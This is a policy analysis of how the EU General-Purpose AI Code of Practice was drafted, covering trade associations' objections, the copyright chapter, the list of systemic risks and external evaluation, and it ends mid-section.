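# DIGITALEUROPE's comments on the drafts of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

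## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and how the Code was drafted

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary way for AI companies to show that they comply with part of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), such as those behind ChatGPT, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into other companies' products. Independent experts wrote the Code in 2024 and 2025, in a process that the European Commission organised, and published three drafts for comment. In the long dispute that followed, technology companies and their trade associations complained that the experts were asking for more than the AI Act requires, while campaigners and rightsholders complained that they were asking for too little. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the digital industry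 in Brussels, was one of these trade associations.

### Who belongs to DIGITALEUROPE

DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025), a paper of recommendations on the AI Act, puts the association's membership at over 45,000 businesses. DIGITALEUROPE's *Information on Elections* (2025), a set of slides for a members' call that March, counts 110 corporate members and 41 national trade associations. Nearly all of the 45,000 businesses must therefore belong through a national association, such as Germany's ZVEI or Britain's techUK.

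DIGITALEUROPE's corporate members included several of the largest developers of AI models. Amazon, Apple and Meta were members as of September 2024, and in March 2025 Google and Microsoft each had a seat on the Executive Board. Google's representative stepped down that June, as DIGITALEUROPE (2025) announced after its board elections. But the board has twenty seats, half of them for national associations. Most of the other corporate seats belonged to industrial and telecoms companies such as Siemens, Bosch, Philips and Ericsson. The president came from Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment.

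Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying in Brussels, has repeatedly described DIGITALEUROPE as a voice for Big Tech. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called that incorrect, and replied that large technology companies are "a small part" of its members, that every member has one vote and that all corporate members pay the same fee. Large technology companies are clearly a minority of the members, but that doesn't settle how much they shape the association's positions. According to the March 2025 slides, US companies held about three in ten of the chair and vice-chair posts in its policy and working groups, roughly as many as European companies. Whatever the balance of influence, members had different stakes in the Code, because a handful train large models and many more buy them, adapt them or build on them.

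### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for GPAI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Parliament and Council have since amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the debate over the drafts of the Code was based on the original text. The rules apply to the provider, which is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

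Article 53 applies to the provider of any GPAI model and contains four main duties:

- keep technical documentation of the model up to date, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give the companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights reservations, the opt-outs by which rightsholders can refuse to have their works mined for text and data;
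- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers of certain open-source models escape the two documentation duties, unless the model falls into the stricter class below.

These provisions are short for the subjects they cover. Article 53, for instance, requires a copyright policy but doesn't set out what a company's web crawler must do when it encounters an opt-out. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a research note for members of the European Parliament, describe the duties as "high-level" and observe that providers could meet them by different technical means. The law's wording was compatible with both the strict technical measures that rightsholders wanted and the freedom to choose that providers wanted.

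The stricter class is for models with systemic risk. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant effect on the EU market that can spread at scale. The main test under Article 51 is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once the total computation used for training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). The provider of a model above that threshold can still argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

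Article 55 adds to the duties of Article 53. The provider has to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It also has to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. In *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the European Commission said it expected this part of the law to matter to only "a small number of providers".

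The lower boundary, between a GPAI model and an ordinary one, was much less clear during the drafting. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) promised guidance "in due time" on what counts as a GPAI model, who counts as a provider, and how far the rules apply to downstream modifiers, the companies that fine-tune or otherwise change another company's model. The guidance was published on 18 July 2025, after the Code was finished. For models that can generate language or turn text into images or video, it set the threshold at 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). Throughout the comment period, therefore, companies that adapted other companies' models could not be sure whether the Code would apply to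 them.

### What a voluntary code is for

Article 56 of the EU AI Act is the legal basis for the Code. It tasks the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, with encouraging and facilitating codes of practice. The AI Office must aim for a code to cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including how providers keep their documentation current, how detailed the summary of training content should be, what the systemic risks are, and how to assess and manage them. A code should contain concrete commitments, with performance indicators where appropriate, and participants should report regularly on how they are carrying out those commitments. A provider with no systemic-risk model can limit itself to the part covering Article 53.

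Providers do not have to sign the Code. Paul, Weiss' law firm briefing, *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, says that the Code creates no legally binding obligations of its own. Andrews' *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty than providers who show compliance in some other way. Signatories can show that they follow the Code's measures, while other providers have to devise their own methods and persuade the Commission that they are adequate.

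Signing the Code still does not provide a safe harbour. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, another law-firm briefing, warns that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance and that the Code "does not provide legal certainty". Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the Commission's promise. The most likely reading is that signatories get more predictable dealings with the regulator but no guarantee of the outcome.

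A company that never meant to sign the Code still had reasons to care about its text. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 bind the company regardless, and an official judging whether its own copyright policy is good enough will probably compare it with the detailed one in the Code. The Code could also stop being optional. Article 56, as it stood during the drafting, let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure that a committee of member-state experts can block. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself, so a provider that hoped the process would fail risked facing compulsory rules instead. Marcelin and Apraxine also expected harmonised standards to supplement the Code within a few years, and those standards would probably draw on it.

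The Commission was under pressure too. A voluntary code that the main providers refuse to sign isn't worth much, and everybody involved knew it.

### How the drafting worked

The AI Office put out a call for participants on 30 July 2024 and held an online kick-off meeting on 30 September. Nearly 1,000 participants took part, according to the European Commission's official page, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Marcelin and Apraxine give nearly 1,400 for the first round, while Corporate Europe Observatory reports nearly 400 approved organisations. Some of these figures probably count people and others organisations. The participants included model providers, companies that build on models, industry associations, rightsholders, civil society groups and academics.

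Four working groups divided up the subject. The first covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how to reduce it through company governance. The AI Office chose independent experts, thirteen by the end, to lead the groups as chairs and vice-chairs ("the Chairs"). The Chairs wrote the text. In a typical round, they published a draft, participants discussed it in online working-group meetings and commented in writing through a survey, a plenary heard a summary, and the Chairs wrote the next version. The Chairs also met representatives of the member states and, in December 2024, members of the European Parliament.

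As the "main addressees" of the Code, in the European Commission's words, model providers attended separate workshops with the Chairs in each round, in addition to the plenary. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, and the fourth was due in the last week of March 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German campaign group LobbyControl, reports that fifteen US companies were on the invitation list, nearly half the total. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and five DIGITALEUROPE members: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon. These five could therefore speak to the Chairs without going through a trade association.

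According to the investigation, which relies a good deal on unnamed insiders, everyone else had less opportunity to contribute. Participants in working-group meetings submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves and there was no chat, so they could respond to a speaker only with an emoji. The Commission had said that all plenary participants would get minutes of the provider workshops, but the investigation's sources said the minutes never arrived. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft.

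Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Both descriptions can be true, because providers were a small minority in the plenary but were also the only participants with regular meetings reserved for them. Complaints about access continued after the comment rounds ended. In a June 2025 opinion article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the text neared completion.

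### Three drafts and very little time

The timetable was tight. Article 56 of the AI Act required codes of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force and seven months after the kick-off meeting.

| Draft | Published | Written comments due | Time to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 days |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days |
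| Third | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days |

Two weeks is little time for a trade association to circulate a draft, collect views from members who disagree with each other, and agree on a text. For the first draft, the working groups met from 18 to 21 November and the plenary on the 22nd, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) announced. The survey closed at noon on the 28th, so anyone who wanted to hear the discussion before writing had six days. The response from ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, is timestamped 12:21 that day.

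The second draft nominally had the longest comment period, but it ran across Christmas and New Year. Written comments were due on Wednesday 15 January, a day before the working-group meeting on governance and two days before the one on copyright, one of the most bitterly contested subjects in the Code. The third draft was due in the week of 17 February but appeared about three weeks late, and participants had until a Sunday to respond.

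Industry objected to the pace early on. In December 2024 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, complained of a "rushed process" in a statement that Marcelin and Apraxine link to. The European Writers' Council, which disagreed with the technology companies about nearly everything else, used almost the same words in a private complaint to the Commission, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The pace was arguably hardest on small organisations, since many relied on one or two people to follow the entire process.

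The Chairs were also short of time. They received 354 written submissions on the first draft and published the second three weeks after submissions closed. In those three weeks they also replaced the draft's structure of goals, measures and sub-measures with one of objectives, commitments and measures. By the third draft they had reduced the Code to 18 commitments: two for all providers, on transparency and copyright, and 16 on safety and security, only for providers of systemic-risk models. The final text was not ready by the 2 May deadline. The Commission received it on 10 July 2025, just over three weeks before the legal duties began to apply.

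## What DIGITALEUROPE and other industry groups said about the drafts

DIGITALEUROPE does not appear to have published comments on any of the three drafts. It may have answered the AI Office's surveys privately, and five of its largest members could speak to the Chairs directly. But its public positions on GPAI models date from November 2023, when the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, and from June 2025, after the last comment round had closed. Other associations publicly criticized the drafts. Most wanted the Chairs to keep the Code within the limits of the Act, whereas DIGITALEUROPE asked legislators in its 2025 paper to change the Act.

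### What DIGITALEUROPE wanted from the Act in 2023

By late 2023 negotiators had settled most of the AI Act but were still arguing over "foundation models", as large models that can serve many purposes were then usually called. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), issued on 23 November with the heads of national associations, named these models and general-purpose AI (GPAI) as one of two unresolved issues, along with overlap with existing laws for particular sectors. DIGITALEUROPE was worried about competitiveness because only 8% of European companies used AI, against a Commission target of 75% for 2030, and the EU had barely 3% of the world's AI unicorns (private start-ups worth over a billion dollars). DIGITALEUROPE (2023) wanted the rules for GPAI to focus on sharing information, cooperating and helping with compliance along the value chain, from the model's developer to the business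 that uses the finished product.

Three days earlier, France, Germany and Italy had called for "mandatory self regulation" of foundation models through codes of conduct. DIGITALEUROPE welcomed this as a step towards limiting the rules for such models to transparency, according to ITPro's *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”*.

The legislators went further than that and added the Article 55 duties for the most advanced models, so DIGITALEUROPE had lost part of the argument before drafting of the Code began. It may well have disliked drafts that spelled out those duties at length, but that is a guess, because its 2023 statements are about a different text.

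### The paper of 4 June 2025

DIGITALEUROPE wrote its June 2025 paper for the "digital simplification package", the Commission's plan to trim several digital laws at once. Most of the paper concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices and machinery, and it never mentions the Code. But DIGITALEUROPE also made three requests in it that would have mattered a great deal to companies working with GPAI models.

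Under Article 111 of the AI Act, a provider that launched a model before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to turn this grace period into a lasting exemption, which would end only if the provider modified the model so heavily that it became a "distinct model" and not just a new version of the old one. Providers of older models would still need a copyright policy and a summary of training content from August 2027. DIGITALEUROPE argued that without the exemption, companies might find it more practical to withdraw older models than to make them comply, and their customers would lose whatever they had built on them.

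This is a fair argument for a small model with a few loyal customers. It is much weaker for a model with systemic risk, since launching in July instead of September doesn't make a model less dangerous. DIGITALEUROPE answered that developers update their models so quickly that many would come into scope anyway. That is probably true, but it also means the exemption would save fewer products.

The Act does not make clear when a deployer (an organisation that uses AI systems in its work) becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, by fine-tuning somebody else's model. DIGITALEUROPE also proposed that this should happen only if the changes are substantial and result in a new model with general-purpose capabilities. A machine builder that fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about its own manuals would presumably remain a deployer, because it has made the model more specialised. DIGITALEUROPE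 said the uncertainty was already deterring companies from investing. It doubted that the Commission's forthcoming guidelines would be enough to reassure them, so it wanted clearer wording in the Act itself.

Those guidelines were expected to identify GPAI models by the computation used to train them. DIGITALEUROPE called this a "useful first filter" but not a durable test on its own, and wanted the Commission to also consider a model's generality and context of use. Two weeks earlier, BSA (2025), the Business Software Alliance, had complained that a rigid computation threshold could misidentify which companies the law covers. DIGITALEUROPE's position was slightly awkward because its proposed exemption for older models relied on computation thresholds to tell a distinct model from a new version.

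DIGITALEUROPE also wanted the AI Office, a directorate inside the Commission's department for digital policy, to be made independent. The office develops rules and guidance, interprets them, investigates companies and issues penalties. DIGITALEUROPE saw this combination of roles as a conflict of interest that also left room for political influence. It singled out the independence of the staff who would carry out external evaluations of systemic-risk models under Article 92, which lets the Commission evaluate models itself, and cited Britain's AI Safety Institute as a body that works separately from regulators.

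DIGITALEUROPE wanted the independent office to have broader powers across the EU, so that national authorities would not each apply the Act differently. But it also wanted an Industry Advisory Council that the office would have to consult, and it wanted to delete the authorities' right to see source code, including under Article 92. It argued that authorities could not keep the code safe and that forced disclosure conflicted with the EU's trade agreement with Japan. It defined source code as the human-readable program, excluding documentation, training data and a model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). An evaluator could therefore have lost access to the code but kept access to the model.

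The paper proposed two clarifications for open-source developers. DIGITALEUROPE wanted models to keep the Act's open-source exemption even if their open licences forbid harmful uses, and open-source components to keep it when a company builds them into a proprietary system.

The Chairs could not have granted any of the three main requests, because they were writing measures for Articles 53 and 55 and had no power to amend Article 111, rewrite the Act's definition of a provider or move the AI Office out of the Commission. The Commission could deal with part of the deployer question in its guidelines, but the rest needed new legislation. DIGITALEUROPE kept pressing for that, and the joint industry letter it published the following March was again about changing the Act (DIGITALEUROPE, 2026).

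A group that accuses the Chairs of exceeding the Act is treating the Act as settled, while DIGITALEUROPE wanted to reopen it. A company can consistently want the Code to stay within the Act and the Act itself to change, but an industry that asks for both has a harder time presenting its objections to the drafts as a defence of what legislators had agreed.

### The case against the second draft

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, made the scope complaint most bluntly. It responded on 19 December 2024, the day the second draft came out. In *EU’s GPAI Code* (2024), CCIA accused the Chairs of reviving ideas that Parliament and the member states had explicitly rejected while negotiating the Act, such as compulsory third-party assessment and different treatment for smaller and larger developers. It also objected to "far-reaching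 copyright measures" and raised the issue of trade secret protection. It warned that, without intervention, the Code could become "an undemocratic vehicle" for overturning the legislative process.

There is a serious argument behind this rhetoric. Elected legislators chose which duties to impose on providers and rejected other proposals. The Code exists to help providers meet the duties they chose. If experts chosen by the AI Office put a rejected proposal into the Code, companies face a new obligation that no parliament has voted for. The Code's voluntary status only partly answers this objection, because the Code is likely to be used as a standard for judging companies. eco, the German association of the internet industry, made the constitutional point more soberly in its comments on the third draft. It said the Act was already a democratically agreed balance of interests, so anyone who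 wanted to add to it should go through a legislative procedure.

Whether the drafts really did add to the Act is a separate question, and it depends heavily on how much detail counts as explaining a duty and how much counts as creating a new one. CCIA gave more examples on its policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project:

- duties that would apply while a company is still developing a model, although many models never reach the market;
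- detailed instructions on how to set up the teams that evaluate models;
- a requirement that evaluations take account of the systems into which other companies build the model, although the provider often can't see what those companies do.

The last of these is the most persuasive on practical grounds. A provider can test its model in a few typical products, but not in thousands of applications that its customers haven't described to it. The complaint about development is less convincing, because a company that waits until launch to look for dangerous capabilities has little time to address them.

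CCIA also argued on its blog that the Code has to offer providers "a meaningful alternative" to demonstrating compliance by their own means. Companies could choose not to sign, which gave the industry leverage over the drafting. In late February 2025, the news service Agence Europe reported that the third draft was taking longer than expected, partly because of uncertainty over whether companies would sign it.

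Other groups were milder. Orgalim's *Joint Industry Statement on the Implementation of the EU AI Act* (20 January 2025) described the Code as an important opportunity to clarify the law, then set out the concerns of its signatories, which included organisations for small businesses and the security sector. On 27 February the European Tech Alliance, which represents European internet companies such as Spotify and Zalando, published a paper on the Code. According to Agence Europe, the alliance wanted the Code to apply only to GPAI providers, ask for appropriate transparency, not require participation in standard-setting organisations, and limit external assessments "to appropriate cases". The alliance was thus prepared to accept some external assessment, whereas CCIA's statement treated compulsory assessment as already ruled out by legislators.

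### The third draft: better, but still too much

The third draft had a shorter list of commitments, but the technology sector remained concerned, according to *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code of practice* (Kroet, 2025). The article, published the day after the draft appeared, quoted CCIA and DOT Europe, another association of large internet companies.

The European Commission told participants that the official survey did not cover the duty to summarise training content, so they had to raise any objections to that duty elsewhere.

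In April, a group of associations wrote an open letter calling the third draft "encouraging" but "still insufficient", and complaining mainly about complexity and reporting. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* counts twelve signatories, but Allied for Startups says in *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI* that it signed alongside twelve others, which would make thirteen. The copy published by the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic (2025) also calls for urgent action on the legal uncertainty facing companies that fine-tune or modify models. DIGITALEUROPE, which is not among the listed signatories, made a similar request in June.

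Associations from Central and Eastern Europe made a similar assessment that month, in a statement that the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic (2025) also published. They welcomed the improvement over the second draft but said that the third still contained elements that "are not present in the AI Act or expand upon it". They asked for further work on copyright, transparency, risk assessment, governance and what providers must do after release, and said the draft put providers of open-source models at a disadvantage. These points cover most of the Code, so it is hard to tell which changes the associations needed and which they merely preferred.

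A joint statement in May was more specific. The version from EuroISPA (2025), which represents internet service providers, said that third-party risk assessment and notification duties went beyond the Act. The associations accepted that the Code could be "a valuable tool to create legal certainty", particularly where technical standards were missing or just emerging. They cited the AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission's programme for expanding AI in Europe, and asked the Commission to simplify the final text. eco's *The Future of AI in Europe* (2025), from 28 May, drew attention to external audits, extensive documentation and unclear consequences for downstream providers, the companies that build products on other companies' models.

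DIGITALEUROPE is not among the listed signatories of the May statement either. National associations that belong to DIGITALEUROPE can sign letters in their own names, so a member's signature would not have committed the federation.

CCIA raised external assessment in its first reaction to the second draft, and the issue appeared again in the May statement five months later. The Chairs had evidently not satisfied the industry on this point, although their changes elsewhere led several associations to acknowledge progress.

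### Companies with different worries

The joint letters make the industry look more united than it was. Companies training the largest models had reason to worry about outside assessors, trade secrets and the cost of the safety measures. Most businesses would never train such a model, and wanted to know whether the rules applied to them and whether model providers would tell them enough to build a lawful product.

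Industry groups disagreed about how the code should treat companies of different sizes. CCIA had listed different treatment for smaller and larger developers among the ideas that legislators had rejected. ACT | The App Association saw progress in the third draft but said that small and medium-sized enterprises were "still being sidelined in practice". Under Article 56 of the Act, reporting commitments in a code should reflect differences in participants' size and capacity, which gives small companies some support on this point.

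Companies also disagreed about documentation, though less openly. The April letter objected to heavy reporting. But a start-up that builds on another company's model may have its own duties under the Act, and it can't meet them without knowing what the model can do, so good documentation from the provider can save it a lot of work. *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers*, from the non-profit appliedAI Institute for Europe, considered the third draft from the point of view of such companies. It welcomed the draft and judged it by whether it would reduce the cost and time of compliance for start-ups, smaller companies and public institutions. Cutting the provider's paperwork doesn't necessarily achieve that, because some of the work may move to the customer.

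*Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the Federation of German Industries (BDI), said that the draft imposed "highly demanding and costly" reporting and compliance burdens, especially on industrial uses of AI. This complaint is puzzling if it refers to manufacturers that merely use a model, because the Code is for companies that provide them. It makes more sense for a manufacturer that might become a provider by fine-tuning a model on its own data, or for one that expects its supplier to pass on the costs. The Chairs could shorten the Code for manufacturers that fine-tune models, but only the Commission's guidance, still unpublished at the time, could clarify whether those manufacturers were providers.

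## Did the drafts go beyond the AI Act? Copyright, systemic risk and external evaluation

Technology associations named copyright, transparency and "burdensome" external risk assessments as their main concerns about the third draft, according to *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*, a blog post by the law firm Slaughter and May. Rightsholders, members of the European Parliament and campaigners complained that the same draft fell short of the Act.

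Both sides could appeal to the Act because its wording is brief. The Code was supposed to help providers meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens", a phrase quoted by Paul, Weiss. The Chairs who wrote the safety chapter similarly said, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, that the chapter specifies "a way of complying" with some of the Act's duties. Extra detail can't be overreach in itself, since a code that merely repeated the Act would be useless. But a measure goes beyond the Act if it serves none of the Act's duties or takes away a choice that legislators left to the provider.

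### Copyright

Article 53(1)(c) requires providers' copyright policies to cover how they identify and comply with rights reservations, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". These opt-outs come from Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which otherwise lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) expanded this one sentence into twelve sub-measures. By March 2025 the Chairs had reduced these to six measures, which Peukert and Castets-Renard presented in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a simpler and clearer version of the same core elements. The final chapter has five measures, according to Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*.

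| Subject | First draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs in robots.txt | Obey them | Obey them | Obey them |
| Other machine-readable opt-outs | Best efforts | Best efforts, for agreed protocols | Obey them, for agreed protocols |
| Datasets from third parties | Due diligence before signing a contract | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawler obeyed robots.txt | No measure |
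| Infringing outputs | Reasonable measures, with encouragement to bind customers by contract | Reasonable efforts to limit memorisation; a ban in the terms of use | Technical safeguards; a ban in the terms of use |
| How the provider handles opt-outs | Publish the information | Let rightsholders obtain it | Let rightsholders obtain it |

Rightsholders were unhappy about the reliance on robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, notes that this use of the file is controversial because it was not the file's original purpose. A newspaper can use robots.txt to keep a crawler off its own site, but a composer whose songs are on a streaming platform has no control over the platform's file. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) makes the same criticism,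 although COMMUNIA campaigns for the public domain and users' rights and is not a natural ally of the music industry.

According to COMMUNIA, the Chair replied throughout the drafting that robots.txt was the only international standard available, so the Code could require only "best efforts" on other opt-outs. This argument is weak because Article 53 does not limit the duty to comply with opt-outs to those that follow an international standard. It doesn't mention best efforts either, so the drafts required less than the Act on this point.

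On 28 March 2025, two days before the comment period closed, a coalition of rightsholders said that the third draft was worse than having no code. Without a code, the AI Office would have to judge a provider's copyright policy against the unqualified wording of Article 53, whereas a weak code would let the provider point to its best efforts. The third draft did say that it left copyright law untouched, so rightsholders could still have sued, but lawsuits are slow and expensive.

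The Chairs then dropped "best efforts" from the final text. Signatories must comply with other opt-out protocols if a standards organisation has adopted them. They must also comply with state-of-the-art protocols that rightsholders widely use, if participants in an EU-level process have generally agreed on them. Those participants include AI companies, which therefore have some influence over which protocols will bind them. The firmer commitment may cover few protocols for a while.

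According to COMMUNIA, the Chairs deleted the measure on third-party datasets after criticism from every category of stakeholder. The measure had a sensible purpose, because a provider whose own crawler obeys opt-outs can still buy a dataset from somebody who ignored them. By the third draft, signatories only had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the seller had obeyed opt-outs, for instance by looking at its website, and did not have to check individual works. That does not seem to go beyond a duty to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 53 still applies to a provider that buys data, but the Code no longer contains a measure on what to check.

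Industry had a better case on outputs, because the Act's example of what a copyright policy must cover, opt-outs, concerns a model's training data rather than its outputs. In the first draft, the Chairs encouraged signatories to supply a model only to customers who promised to take measures against repeated output "identical or recognisably similar" to protected works. That would have made AI companies supervise their customers' products. Civil society groups also objected, because a customer could hardly keep such a promise without automatic filters, which also block lawful quotation and parody.

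The Chairs dropped the measures aimed at customers' systems in the second draft. In the third, they turned to memorisation, a model's tendency to store and reproduce passages of its training material. They later abandoned that wording because memorisation is a technical term with no legal definition. But the final measure is not obviously weaker than the third draft's. Signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" that prevent their models from reproducing training content in an infringing way, whereas the third draft covered only models that did so repeatedly. Providers of open-source models can warn users about infringing uses in the documentation instead of banning them in their licences.

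Whether this goes beyond the Act depends partly on who is responsible when a chatbot reproduces a protected text, which was unclear in EU law when the Chairs were writing. In April 2025 a Hungarian court referred a dispute between a press publisher, Like Company, and Google to the EU Court of Justice. It was the Court's first case on generative AI. The Hungarian court asked whether a chatbot's provider infringes the publisher's rights when the chatbot's answers contain parts of the publisher's articles, and whether the exception for text and data mining covers training. The Chairs had to finish the Code without a ruling. If the exception does not cover training, obeying opt-outs isn't enough to make training lawful, and much of the copyright chapter is based on a wrong assumption.

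The clearest cases of overreach were two smaller copyright requirements. The first draft required signatories to publish how they handle opt-outs and to name their crawlers. The Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content but only to "put in place" a copyright policy, so legislators had apparently chosen not to require that the policy be public. Signatories that own a search engine would also have had to ensure that opting out didn't make a website harder to find in search results. That would protect publishers from having to choose between allowing AI training and losing readers, but it regulates search engines more than models. In the third draft, the Chairs only encouraged signatories to protect search visibility, and replaced the duty to publish with a duty to let affected rightsholders obtain the information. COMMUNIA calls the loss of public disclosure a missed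 opportunity. Disclosure may have been better policy, but the industry was right that the Act didn't require it.

### Systemic risk

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must result from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

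Under the first draft, signatories would have treated six things as systemic risks:

- offensive cyber capabilities;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over powerful autonomous models;
- the use of models to automate AI research;
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation, including disinformation and election interference;
- large-scale illegal discrimination.

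Discrimination fits the definition of systemic risk least well. It is a serious harm to fundamental rights, but a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate against thousands of people, so the risk is hardly specific to the most advanced models. A provider could reasonably object to a list that treated discrimination as a systemic risk for every such model, regardless of whether the model's capabilities made the problem worse.

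The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the compulsory list to four risks: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which now included automated AI research. It moved discrimination to a second list, of risks "for potential consideration", along with privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material, democratic processes and the environment. The Chairs said they had kept the risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that other laws, such as the EU's data protection and platform rules, were better suited to some of the rest.

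Critics called the second list optional, which is nearly right. Signatories had to assess a further risk if they could reasonably foresee that their model would pose it and if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But they made that judgement themselves, and the Chairs' note refers to additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate".

Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that appointed experts were treating fundamental rights and public security differently, although the definition agreed in the negotiations names both. CCIA had made the same argument about the experts' authority three months earlier, but to complain that the Chairs were asking for too much. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, also objected to the narrower range of risks and called the safeguards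 "considerably diluted from the first draft".

The MEPs had the stronger case that providers should have to look for such risks. Recital 110, one of the Act's introductory explanatory paragraphs, mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that international approaches have identified. The Chairs also had a point, because a provider that looks carefully may find that its model adds nothing to a problem that weaker models already cause.

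The final text accommodates both arguments fairly well. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same four risks compulsory for every model in scope. Signatories must also list other possible risks under the five headings in the Act's definition, which include fundamental rights, determine which of them meet the definition, and describe the process in their report to the AI Office. A signatory can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, but only after going through this process.

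The two groups of risks are still treated differently later on. For the four compulsory risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. For the others, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This seems reasonable, as it is much easier to measure whether a model can find software vulnerabilities than how much it erodes freedom of expression.

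Some of the examples on the longer list stretch the Act. Signatories must consider "non-human welfare" and "concentration of power" when they look for risks, and neither phrase is in the Act's definition of systemic risk. The definition does include "society as a whole", which is broad enough to cover concentration of power, but animal welfare is harder to fit in. Still, signatories have to assess such a risk further only if it meets every part of the definition, so the extra burden is probably small.

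CCIA's complaint about duties during development is weak, because Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate the risks of developing a model as well as those of releasing and using it. CCIA had a stronger case about models that never reach the market, and the Chairs clarified in the third draft that providers need not notify the AI Office of a model they don't intend to place on the EU market.

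CCIA had also objected that providers can't see how customers use their models. The first draft required evaluations both in a typical product and in whatever system would reveal the model's "maximum potential to pose systemic risks". In the final chapter, Samwald and colleagues accept that providers can't test for products they don't know about, and ask signatories to match evaluations to the model's expected use, taking account of planned integrations and those they know about for similar models.

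### External evaluation

Article 55(1)(a) requires state-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing, but does not specify who should carry it out. Recital 114 says that providers should do so "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not themselves impose duties. On a plain reading, legislators left open the choice between internal and external testers.

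Under the first draft, signatories would normally ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, for example by the AI Office and other suitable evaluators. The Chairs were clearly unsure how far this requirement should go, since they asked participants when such testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive, and how to allow for "the current immaturity of the industry".

The third draft set out a firmer duty. From 2 November 2025, signatories would have to get independent assessors to examine a new model before release, covering every systemic risk the signatories had identified. They could skip this if the new model was derived from a safe one without becoming riskier, or was at least as safe as a model already on the market. The Chairs chose the November date to give companies time to find assessors. They also let providers turn down any assessor who would not protect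 trade secrets, even if that left them with no assessor. The Ada Lovelace Institute, otherwise critical of the draft, welcomed the tighter conditions because they made it harder for providers to "self-exclude".

The duty in the final Code is slightly narrower. It requires external *model evaluations*, the term used in Article 55(1)(a), whereas the third draft required external risk assessments that included such evaluations. The final duty has two exceptions.

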